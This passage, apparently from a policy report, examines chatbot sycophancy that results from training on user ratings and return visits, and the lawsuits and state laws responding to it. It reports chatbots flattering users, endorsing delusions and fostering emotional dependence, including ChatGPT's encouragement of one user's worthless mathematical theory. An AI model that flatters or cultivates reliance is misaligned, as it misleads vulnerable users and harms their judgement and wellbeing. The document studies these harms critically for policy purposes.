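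Users are best protected from flattery when they ask for code, because they can run it, as Cursor's customers could with the edits they kept or deleted. A business is less protected when it asks for something it can't test. An employee may enjoy hearing that a weak sales plan is excellent, and the manager who renews the contract may see only that staff use the tool every day. The manager then treats daily use as evidence of value, much as OpenAI does.

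Developers also tend to sell similar models to businesses and to the public, and the checks programmers make on a model's code do nothing to improve its advice about a divorce. Anthropic, for example, relies on business contracts and subscriptions. Its classifier found sycophancy in a quarter of the conversations in which people asked Claude for relationship advice, even though the company shows no ads.

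### What developers say they optimise for

OpenAI's stated position has changed little since August 2025, when it played down time spent but said it tracked return visits. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes a section of the Spec, "No other objectives", in which the company commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

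The word "non-beneficial" leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial. If the company treats a return visit as a sign that ChatGPT helped, time spent by people who keep returning will look beneficial almost by definition.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a Spec reorganised around five values. One of them, human agency, bears directly on engagement. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that made people dependent on its approval would conflict with this value even if they were delighted with it. Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

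Anthropic says its equivalent document, Claude's constitution, guides how it trains the model. The company describes being "genuinely helpful" as one of its core principles and writes that the most useful conversation might be a short one. OpenAI and Anthropic say much the same about time spent, but OpenAI takes return visits as evidence of usefulness, while Anthropic lists them among the measures that can diverge from it.

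Outsiders can check some of this by using the products, for example by seeing whether Claude carries ads. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how closely its models follow the Spec, and independent researchers could run similar ones. But such tests examine a model's answers, not the training and release decisions covered by a promise about what the company optimises for. OpenAI acknowledges that commitments like "No other objectives" go beyond behaviour that anyone can measure directly.

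The best evidence would come from cases where the measures disagreed. If OpenAI published a list of candidate models that it rejected for flattering people even though they raised daily use, its claim would be much easier to believe. The evidence so far is mixed, because the company withdrew HH and cut the teasers, but its leaders also set a target of 5 per cent more daily users. That target doesn't strictly contradict the promise about time spent, since someone can visit every day for one minute. A similar list would be just as useful from Anthropic, which has not said how much weight it gives to its users' ratings or return visits.

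OpenAI could also test its belief that return visits indicate usefulness. It could randomly assign users to one of two models for three months and have independent experts judge a sample of the conversations without knowing which model people had returned to more. If the more popular model regularly gave better advice, Anthropic's doubts would look overcautious. If it did so for coding but not for quarrels, developers would know not to rely on return visits to judge advice about quarrels.

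Researchers without access to company records could repeat the farewell study on ChatGPT and Claude, or send the same requests from free and paid ChatGPT accounts. If the same model used more hooks or flattery on the free tier, that would be strong evidence against OpenAI's promise. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence in its favour, because if a company trains one model for both tiers, any effect of advertising would reach subscribers too.

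## Lawsuits and government investigations

In the two-developer game, flattery benefited the developers because each bore only a quarter of the harm. A lawsuit can raise that share by making a developer compensate the people its chatbot has hurt. By October 2026 OpenAI faced suits from nine American states and dozens of private plaintiffs, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). But these suits give the company a reason to change how it uses ratings and return visits only if that use affects how much it has to pay, and plaintiffs can often win without proving much about training.

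### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most of the private suits claim that ChatGPT has a defective design, meaning that it is dangerous even when it works as designed. Liability for such a defect is strict, so plaintiffs don't have to prove that the maker was careless. California courts accept either of two tests. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the family in the best-known case, Raine v. OpenAI, makes this argument. A jury could decide whether ChatGPT fails this test by reading the conversations, without hearing anything about thumbs-up ratings.

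The second test compares a design's risks with its benefits, and the weight OpenAI gave to user approval could be central to it. A plaintiff would want to show that OpenAI could have given approval less weight and still made GPT-4o useful. GPT-5 is some evidence of this, since OpenAI trained it to score lower on sycophancy. OpenAI could answer that it had no such method when it first released GPT-4o in May 2024, although Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

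Before applying either test, a court must accept that a chatbot is a product rather than a service or a form of speech. The law firm Tyson & Mendes says Raine appears to be the first case to test this, though another family had already made similar claims against Character.AI, a companion app.

A failure-to-warn claim depends more on what the company knew. The plaintiff has to show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, of a danger that users did not, and that a warning would have made a difference. In a case about user signals, the danger would be that training on approval can produce a chatbot that endorses delusions or reckless plans. OpenAI's post-mortem on the April 2025 update helps plaintiffs because it says the company had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", as a Georgetown Law brief by four former federal officials points out. The brief also lists what outsiders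 still don't know, including what OpenAI's internal research had found about sycophancy before the release, who approved the release, and how the company informed users afterwards.

States mostly rely on consumer protection law, which forbids deceptive and unfair business practices. Under the Florida test, quoted in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances". Training on user ratings is not deceptive in itself, so a state would have to show that the company's public statements misrepresented the product, for example by calling it safe when the company knew that the training made it less safe. OpenAI's statement that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT could become evidence if internal documents contradicted it.

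A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that its benefits do not outweigh. Training on user signals fits this definition better. People can't see how much weight a developer gives to approval, and those flattered by a chatbot tend to think it is objective, so they have little chance of protecting themselves. The developer can reply that user signals have benefits, such as revealing a chatbot's faults.

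### The California cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parents say ChatGPT cut Adam off from the people close to him, and they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, and a violation of California's unfair competition law. Tyson & Mendes quote the complaint's allegation of "heightened sycophancy", which the family links to a plan to dominate the market by making users emotionally reliant.

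The dates make it harder to blame OpenAI's reward for thumbs-up ratings. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the company released HH, the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. If OpenAI added the reward only in that update, as it says, the reward can't have affected his conversations. The family would need evidence about how earlier versions of GPT-4o were trained, such as OpenAI's use of users' side-by-side choices, which the Wall Street Journal reported.

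More families and users sued in the following months. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated cases from several counties as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431 (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The proceeding covers twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs, reports in its *Case Update* that the court found the cases share questions of law and fact. Coordination saves the parties from repeating the preliminary work in every county, but it doesn't decide whether ChatGPT harmed anyone.

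Several of these complaints accuse OpenAI of wanting its users to become dependent. One plaintiff, Allan Brooks, spent weeks developing a worthless mathematical theory with ChatGPT's encouragement. His *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed by Tech Justice Law, alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic", knowing that some users would suffer depression and psychosis, and sold it without a warning. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), about another suicide, alleges OpenAI designed GPT-4o for sycophantic conversation "to keep the user hooked and engaged".

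The public evidence doesn't show that OpenAI intended to make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI has admitted that the model became sycophantic and that its training probably contributed, but says it didn't intend this. A plaintiff can win a strict-liability claim without proving intent, so intent matters less than the wording of the complaints might suggest. It matters more for punitive damages, which a California court can add to compensation when a defendant has acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

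Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits on 14 October 2026 and expect the cases to join the coordinated proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December, reports that the families are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### The dispute over cause

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its answer to the suit, reported by Claims Journal (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

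If both facts are true, they make it harder for a jury to decide what would have happened without ChatGPT. They don't settle the case, because bad advice can still harm someone who was already at risk, and a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one answer and make matters worse in the next.

OpenAI also blames misuse, arguing that Raine broke its terms of service, which TechSpot reports forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations* reports that the company also says the terms don't let teenagers use ChatGPT without a parent's consent. OpenAI also relies on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people publish on them. Whether this covers text written by a company's own model is disputed.

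In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is weaker against a claim about flattery, because a developer can foresee that a chatbot trained for approval will agree with people who are wrong, even if the company can't foresee which people.

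A plaintiff who specifically blames user signals must prove that ChatGPT's answers did harm and also that rewarding the model based on those signals changed the answers. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning, so a developer could argue that its model would have flattered the user anyway.

Experts could test this by sending the user's messages to two versions of the model that differ only in whether the reward included user approval. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the version trained on approval endorses a delusion in 30 of 100 attempts and the other version in 20. If R is the first rate divided by the second, the share of the first version's bad answers that the reward accounts for is

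share = 1 − 1/R

R is 1.5 here, so the reward accounts for one-third of the bad answers, and any particular one would probably have occurred without it. A civil plaintiff usually has to show that the reward more likely than not caused the bad answer, which would require an R above 2. Some American courts have used this doubling of risk as a rule of thumb in toxic chemical cases.

Long conversations change the result. If the harm occurs only when the chatbot endorses the delusion twice in a row, and the two answers are independent, the rates become 9 per cent and 4 per cent, so R is 2.25, which is enough. A modest effect on each answer could therefore be decisive for someone who talked to ChatGPT for weeks.

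Only OpenAI has the models and records needed for such a test, so plaintiffs depend on discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. They may not ask for the test, because a family that challenges the chatbot's whole design, including its memory, human manner and safeguards, doesn't have to say how much of the harm came from the reward.

The table separates the main allegations from the evidence that is already public. No court has made a finding on any of them.

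| Allegation | Public evidence | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered users to a harmful degree | OpenAI's post-mortem; published conversations | Admits this of the April 2025 update |
| Training on user approval contributed | The post-mortem; the Journal's report on side-by-side choices | Says the thumbs reward probably did, in that update |
| OpenAI wanted users to become dependent | Usage targets and return-visit tracking, which also fit other motives | Denies optimising for time spent |
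| The flattery caused a particular person's harm | That person's conversations and history | Denies it in Raine |

### The suits against Character.AI

Character.AI is closer than OpenAI to ending its private litigation. A family sued the company in 2024 over a teenager's death, and the judge let most of the claims proceed. Bloomberg Government reports that she also rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. The ruling therefore removed a legal obstacle for later plaintiffs but didn't establish that the app had harmed the teenager.

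Character.AI and its co-defendant Google settled lawsuits brought by families before trial in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). Nothing reported about the settlement suggests that it restricts training on engagement. The article also says that Character.AI and Meta had barred minors from their chatbots. That reduces the number of vulnerable users and the risk of another suit over a child, but it leaves the reward for everyone else unchanged.

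Kentucky sued Character.AI in the same month. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls this the first state action against an AI chatbot. The attorney general alleges that the app exposes children to sexual conduct, exploitation and substance abuse. The suit relies on data privacy laws and laws against unfair or deceptive practices, which other states also have.

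### Federal and state investigators

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to report on their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave them 45 days to respond and listed how companies "monetize user engagement" among the subjects of the study.

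An honest answer to that question might reveal much about how developers weigh user signals. But the FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so it need not accuse anyone. More than a year later, it doesn't appear to have published any results.

On 9 December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and territories wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to California Insider. They warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking state law. The letter cited at least six deaths to which chatbots had allegedly contributed, including two teenage suicides and a murder-suicide, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

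The attorneys general classed sycophantic outputs as dark patterns, designs that steer people into acting against their own interests, such as subscriptions made deliberately hard to cancel. They also told companies to separate decisions about revenue from decisions about safety. No company appears to have publicly agreed to do so, and the demand would not stop a release team from choosing models based on how often users return.

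Forty-two attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* in the newsletter theinnovationattorney. The subpoena covered advertising, health data, the treatment of children and older people, model specifications, sycophancy, and how OpenAI engages and retains users. Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) that OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the concerns seriously.

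If the newsletter's list is right, the states could use the subpoena to obtain facts missing from every public account of GPT-4o, such as the weight given to user approval and the size of HH's lead in return visits. Unlike a letter, a subpoena can be enforced in court. But the states may keep what they receive confidential unless they use it in a lawsuit.

### Florida's complaint

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and named Sam Altman personally as a defendant. PPC Land counts ten claims, including strict liability, negligence and public nuisance as well as deceptive and unfair practices. The complaint's main allegations about flattery and dependence are these:

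- OpenAI and Altman "make money through ChatGPT affirming whatever users tell it" (paragraph 104).
- Sycophancy was a feature "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations, regardless of truth or safety" (also paragraph 104).
- ChatGPT imitates empathy in order "to supplant human relationships", which gives OpenAI more conversations to train on and leads people to buy more expensive subscriptions (paragraph 105).
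- ChatGPT's answers purposely prolong conversations and suggest new topics, with the same two benefits to OpenAI (paragraph 107).

The state supports these allegations mainly with evidence of how ChatGPT behaves. It cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is hard to interpret because many people ask for things that a helpful assistant should agree to. The state's stronger evidence comes from Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, who found that ChatGPT agreed with Allan Brooks in 86 per cent of its messages to him and flattered him in 91 per cent. The flattery is clear, but the figures come from one extreme case and can't show why the model behaved that way.

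The complaint also relies on the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, which can't show that heavy use made people lonelier.

Florida's section on how OpenAI profits from users doesn't mention thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side comparisons or the A/B test that favoured HH. These would be better evidence for the state than the word "feature", given what OpenAI has admitted about its ratings reward. But they would also support the view that the company misread its data, which is less damning than a plan to manipulate people.

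The financial explanation is plausible for a user who has not yet subscribed. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told Brooks he needed a paid plan to continue his work, and he bought one immediately. The explanation is weaker for someone who already pays a flat fee, unless longer conversations keep them subscribed or provide useful training data.

Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and the law counts a violation as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends on what counts as one violation. If a court treated each of 100,000 misled users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 billion. The court could also count a misleading advertisement as a single violation, which would make the penalty trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

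### Eight more states and the Meta settlement

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the complaints, which the same outside lawyers had helped bring. All of these states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

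The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not, especially for children. Bernard and Hendrix write that the states also treat some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and increase engagement. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that the chatbot's agreeableness builds trust, encouraging people to confide in it and spend more time talking to it. The states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT operates.

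OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. In August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter safeguards. It also said that state policy should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". This argument fits the two-company game, in which a burden on only one developer helps its rival.

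The states have used this approach before. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta over the effects of its social networks on young people, and Meta settled in August 2026. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the settlement was $18 billion, while *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* reports that the same legal strategy won $942 million from Meta. The two figures may cover different things.

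The Meta case is useful to the states because it was also about features that kept people using a product and what the company told parents. A defendant has a harder time blaming other people's posts when the claims are about its own design and statements. Bernard and Hendrix note that the suits against OpenAI also repeat the Meta case's claim that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

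The Meta settlement is an agreement, not a court's finding that Meta's design caused harm, so it doesn't bind a judge in Iowa or Kansas. It also concerned social media, where the company chooses which posts to show, while a chatbot writes its own answers. That difference may help the states, since OpenAI can't easily say that someone else wrote ChatGPT's answers. The settlement's clearest effect on chatbot developers is on how much they should expect to pay. At $18 billion, it is six times the annual rate of ChatGPT's advertising revenue after Cyber Monday.

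### Effects on training so far

No court is known to have ruled on whether a developer may train a chatbot on user feedback. The rulings so far concern earlier stages of litigation. In April 2026, for example, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Courthouse News reports that OpenAI wanted the case to give way to a similar one in state court, and that Seeborg accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law. His ruling let the case continue in federal court without deciding its merits.

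No settlement is known to have changed the use of ratings or return visits in training. Companies have responded to the suits mainly with parental controls, age limits and separate products for teenagers. These measures address the claims that draw the most sympathy, and they cost a developer much less than making its chatbot less pleasant for adults would.

The timing of events at OpenAI also suggests that litigation had little influence on its training reward in 2025. The company launched the less sycophantic GPT-5 on 7 August, nearly three weeks before the Raine family sued. Turley's target of 5 per cent more daily users and Altman's request for better use of user signals both came after the suit. Legal risk may still have made the company more careful in ways it has not disclosed.

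That evidence supports the fourth premise for 2025 but is less useful for late 2026, because the subpoena and all nine state suits against OpenAI came after it. A large penalty would discourage flattery only if the company expected to pay less after reducing flattery. A court order could affect training more directly. For instance, it could require OpenAI to test each new model for sycophancy before release, or to show that a rise in return visits did not come from flattery. To get such an order, the states would probably have to prove how OpenAI used its user signals, which Florida has not yet tried to do in its complaint.

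## Laws against chatbot designs that maximise engagement

A statute can bind every developer at once, whereas a court order binds only the company that lost the case. Developers covered by the same statute don't have to fear losing users to a rival whose chatbot still flatters them, and they don't need a private agreement that might break antitrust law. A statute's effect on the use of ratings depends on what it regulates. Legislators could regulate the training reward, the decision to release a model, product features such as notifications, the chatbot's answers, or what the company must disclose. So far they have mostly chosen features, answers and disclosure, and mostly for users under 18.

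Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026) counts twelve American states with laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in California, Hawaii and New York were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. In drafts, California legislators tried to define flattery by its link to engagement, but abandoned the attempt.

### California's first attempts

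Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law defines a companion chatbot as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of keeping up a relationship over several conversations, regardless of how the company markets it. ChatGPT and Gemini can therefore qualify, according to *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

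Under SB 243, operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. For users they know to be minors, operators must also show a break reminder every three hours and take reasonable steps against sexual content. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that people harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. None of these duties concerns ratings or return visits. Earlier drafts would have banned points and similar rewards that encourage children to use a platform more often, but legislators dropped the ban during negotiations, according to Built In.

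A stricter bill, AB 1064, reached Newsom in the same year. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. A California Legislature analysis of the bill cited the experiment in which Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users' ratings, which gave legislators evidence about training as well as about individual tragedies. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. A language model can produce almost any text if a user tries hard enough to elicit it, so a developer would struggle to show that its chatbot was incapable of harm.

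Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI to propose a ballot measure for 2026. Child-safety and civil-society groups objected that OpenAI was helping to write its own regulations. One of them, Children Now, wrote that the measure had "numerous loopholes, partial protections, and serious limitations" on enforcement. The sponsors halted the campaign, and legislators used the measure's framework for two parallel bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023.

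Only SB 1119 appears to have become law. AB 2023 reached the California Senate, where the Judiciary Committee treated the two as companion bills. But *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), written just after Newsom signed SB 1119, describes that bill as California's second companion chatbot statute, after SB 243.

### How "sycophantic" dropped out of SB 1119

The version of SB 1119 that the Assembly committee considered on 1 July 2026 required operators to prevent "excessively sycophantic" answers to children. It defined sycophancy as validating what a user prefers or wants "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Sycophancy counted as excessive if it was likely to undermine the user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The definition was unusually close to the commercial explanation, since it made a developer's pursuit of engagement part of the offence.

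On 17 August legislators deleted both definitions and instead listed specific behaviour, including disproportionate flattery. They also gave examples of how an operator might prevent it, starting with "model training", and added a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors. On 28 August they removed the examples and the general duty (drafts in CalMatters, 2026; dates in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots*, 2026). The Assembly passed the bill three days later, with a final vote of 64 to 4 according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

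Removing the reference to training mattered less than removing the definition. The 17 August draft never required a developer to change its training reward, because it also accepted changes to the system prompt or any other equally effective measure. Now that the definition is gone, a prosecutor can show that a chatbot flattered a child without asking why it does so, and the developer has no reason to explain.

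### What Adam's Law requires

Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Those that admit children must:

- Take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", from "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support", and from suggesting that the child needs to come back often.
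- Turn off notifications and memory of past conversations by default, with some room for memory at 16 and 17, and limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.
- Assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take steps to reduce them.
- Use a child's personal information only as far as necessary to provide the service, keep users safe or comply with the law.
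- Tell children that they are talking to an AI, publish a child safety policy and submit to independent audits, with the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots.

The parental control that turns off memory may also reduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agree too readily more often when they have a profile of the user, and a chatbot without memory has less information to build one from. The time limits do less, because they cap time spent, which OpenAI already says it doesn't optimise for. A teenager who comes back for two hours every day would still count as fully retained.

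The restriction on personal information comes closest to regulating the training reward. A thumbs-up from a 14-year-old's account, stored with the conversation it refers to, is probably personal information, and using it to train a later model is arguably not necessary to provide the current service. But the law lets an operator use such information to "provide or maintain" a service, and a developer could argue that maintaining a chatbot includes improving it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked legislators to ban training on children's conversations outright, but the final text does not. Even if a court reads the restriction strictly, a developer could train on adults' ratings and offer the resulting model to children.

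The duty to assess risks before release would have applied to an update like HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025, if it changed ChatGPT's performance enough to count as a substantial modification. OpenAI would have had to examine the risk of severe psychological harm to children, among other harms, and to have measures against disproportionate flattery. The Model Behavior team, which thought HH felt off, could then have objected on legal grounds as well. But if several candidates pass the assessment, a company can still legally choose the one that brings users back most often.

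Audits could reveal more than the assessments. An auditor is entitled to all documents reasonably necessary for the audit, which might include records of the weight given to user approval in training. The public will see only a high-level summary, and the state attorney general can get the full report only for cause.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. For a negligent violation in which a chatbot flattered 20,000 children, the maximum would be $100 million. An earlier draft counted every offending answer as a separate violation, which could have multiplied that sum many times. Families can also sue for actual damages, but they must show serious distress to claim for emotional harm.

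SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special protections for minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but the replacements do not start until July. For six months, California may have no rule requiring break reminders for children.

SB 1119 was one of 13 bills that Newsom signed that day to protect children online (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Another requires social media companies to remove "addictive" tools such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16, or keep those users out. That approach suits products that hold people's attention through separate features, but a chatbot that keeps somebody talking by agreeing with them has no such feature to remove, because the agreement is part of its answers. A third bill bans AI chatbot toys for four years, which avoids having to define which designs are addictive.

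### Colorado, Connecticut, Washington and New York

All twelve state laws require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to respond when users express suicidal thoughts. All except New York's and Rhode Island's also impose duties towards minors. These generally include taking measures to stop chatbots from using manipulative techniques to increase engagement, such as offering points, and from encouraging emotional dependence.

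The wording of Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act comes closest to covering training. As quoted by Tobey and colleagues, it requires companies to take reasonable steps against "formulating, structuring, or optimizing" answers that simulate emotional dependence or cut the user off from support in real life. Reinforcement learning optimises responses, so a lawyer could argue that a reward encouraging such answers breaks the law. But the clause concerns chatbots that act dependent, like the companion in the farewell study that told users "I exist solely for you". A chatbot that calmly takes a teenager's side in every quarrel may make the teenager dependent on it without simulating dependence itself.

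The Colorado attorney general proposed rules on 11 August 2026 to explain what counts as reasonable, and took comments until 26 October. Under the proposal, the attorney general would consider what safeguards were available and how well they worked, and whether the company had tested its chatbot, monitored it, fixed problems and kept records. Tobey and colleagues expect the final rules to influence courts elsewhere, because the other states offer no comparable guidance. If they do, a developer's internal sycophancy tests could become the main evidence of whether it obeyed the law. A company that had run no such tests, like OpenAI before it released HH, would have little evidence that it had complied.

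Connecticut took the approach that Newsom had rejected. A company may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. The list of these interactions is longer than in other states. The law gives developers a strong reason to test before release or to exclude minors. Exclusion is a realistic response, since Character.AI had already barred minors before the law passed.

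Washington prohibits chatbots from expressly claiming to any user that they are human, while several other states prohibit this only with minors. New York's law requires only disclosure and crisis procedures. A stricter New York bill, based on the language of AB 1064, had passed by July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In September, Tobey and colleagues still listed New York as a state without extra protection for minors, which suggests that the bill had not yet become law.

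### Federal, European and Chinese rules

Congress was still considering several chatbot proposals in September 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one of them, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors. President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and asked for a proposal for a federal statute to override them.

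The executive order cannot repeal state laws, and it said that the proposed federal statute should exempt child safety laws. That exemption would probably protect most of California's new rules. It also gives states a reason to limit their laws to children, since Congress could more easily override a law against chatbots flattering adults.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers adults, has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability. Companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

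It is unclear whether this covers flattery that a model has picked up from users' ratings. Under the article, a distorting effect is enough, but the technique itself must be purposefully manipulative, and a developer that added thumbs-up ratings to make its chatbot more useful would deny that purpose. The article also requires significant harm, which excludes most everyday flattery. The harm might be significant enough if someone followed a chatbot's advice to open a café and the business failed, but not if they merely became surer of being right about a flatmate.

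The European Commission has planned a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns and addictive design in consumer products. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act is unlikely to bind any chatbot developer for some years.

China's internet regulator was more direct in draft rules on human-like AI services, published for comment on 27 December 2025. Under the draft, companies could not design services with the goal of replacing people's social lives, controlling their psychology or inducing addiction and dependence. They would need a user's separate consent before training on that user's conversations, and would have to remind users to take a break after two hours. Larger services would also have to carry out safety assessments.

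The ban on certain design goals covers developers' intentions, which the American laws mostly don't, but companies rarely write down dependence as a goal. OpenAI tracked return visits as a sign of usefulness, and an inspector reading its plans would have read that this was the purpose. The consent rule is easier to enforce because a company either has consent or doesn't. The rule would change whose conversations a developer can train on, but not what the reward favours. People who are fond of a chatbot may be more willing to consent, so the remaining data could reflect an even stronger preference for agreement.

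### Which part of the process each law reaches

| Law | Training reward | Release decision | Product features | Answers | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force | No | No | Break reminders for minors | Self-harm; sexual content for minors | AI notice |
| California SB 1119, mostly from July 2027 | Perhaps, through limits on children's data | Risk assessment | Memory, notifications and time limits | Flattery and reliance | AI notice, safety policy, audit summary |
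| Colorado, from 2027 | Perhaps, through "optimizing" | Testing counts under proposed rules | Parental controls | Simulated dependence | AI notice |
| Connecticut, from 2027 | No | Ban for minors if certain harms are foreseeable | Only through the ban | Only through the ban | AI notice |
| Washington, from 2027 | No | No | Engagement techniques aimed at minors | Claims to be human | AI notice |
| New York, in force | No | No | No | Suicide and self-harm | AI notice |
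| EU AI Act, Article 5, in force | Unclear | Ban on harmful manipulative systems | If manipulative | If manipulative | Under a separate article |
| China, draft of December 2025 | Consent to train on chats; no goal of dependence | Safety assessment | Break reminders | Emotional manipulation | AI notice |

None of these laws limits how much weight developers can give user approval in training or requires them to publish that weight. The 42 attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 came closer, asking companies that discovered sycophantic outputs to publish the specific changes they then made to training data, fine-tuning and evaluation.

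A law that regulates answers can still affect training indirectly. If a developer has to stop its chatbot from flattering children, the most reliable way may be to penalise flattery in the reward, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Adding an instruction for users under 18 may be cheaper. OpenAI first reduced HH's flattery in April 2025 by adding an instruction for all users. The requirement to take "reasonable measures" allows either method, so the law's effect on training depends on how well an instruction works and how closely anyone checks.

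### A warm answer that is also correct

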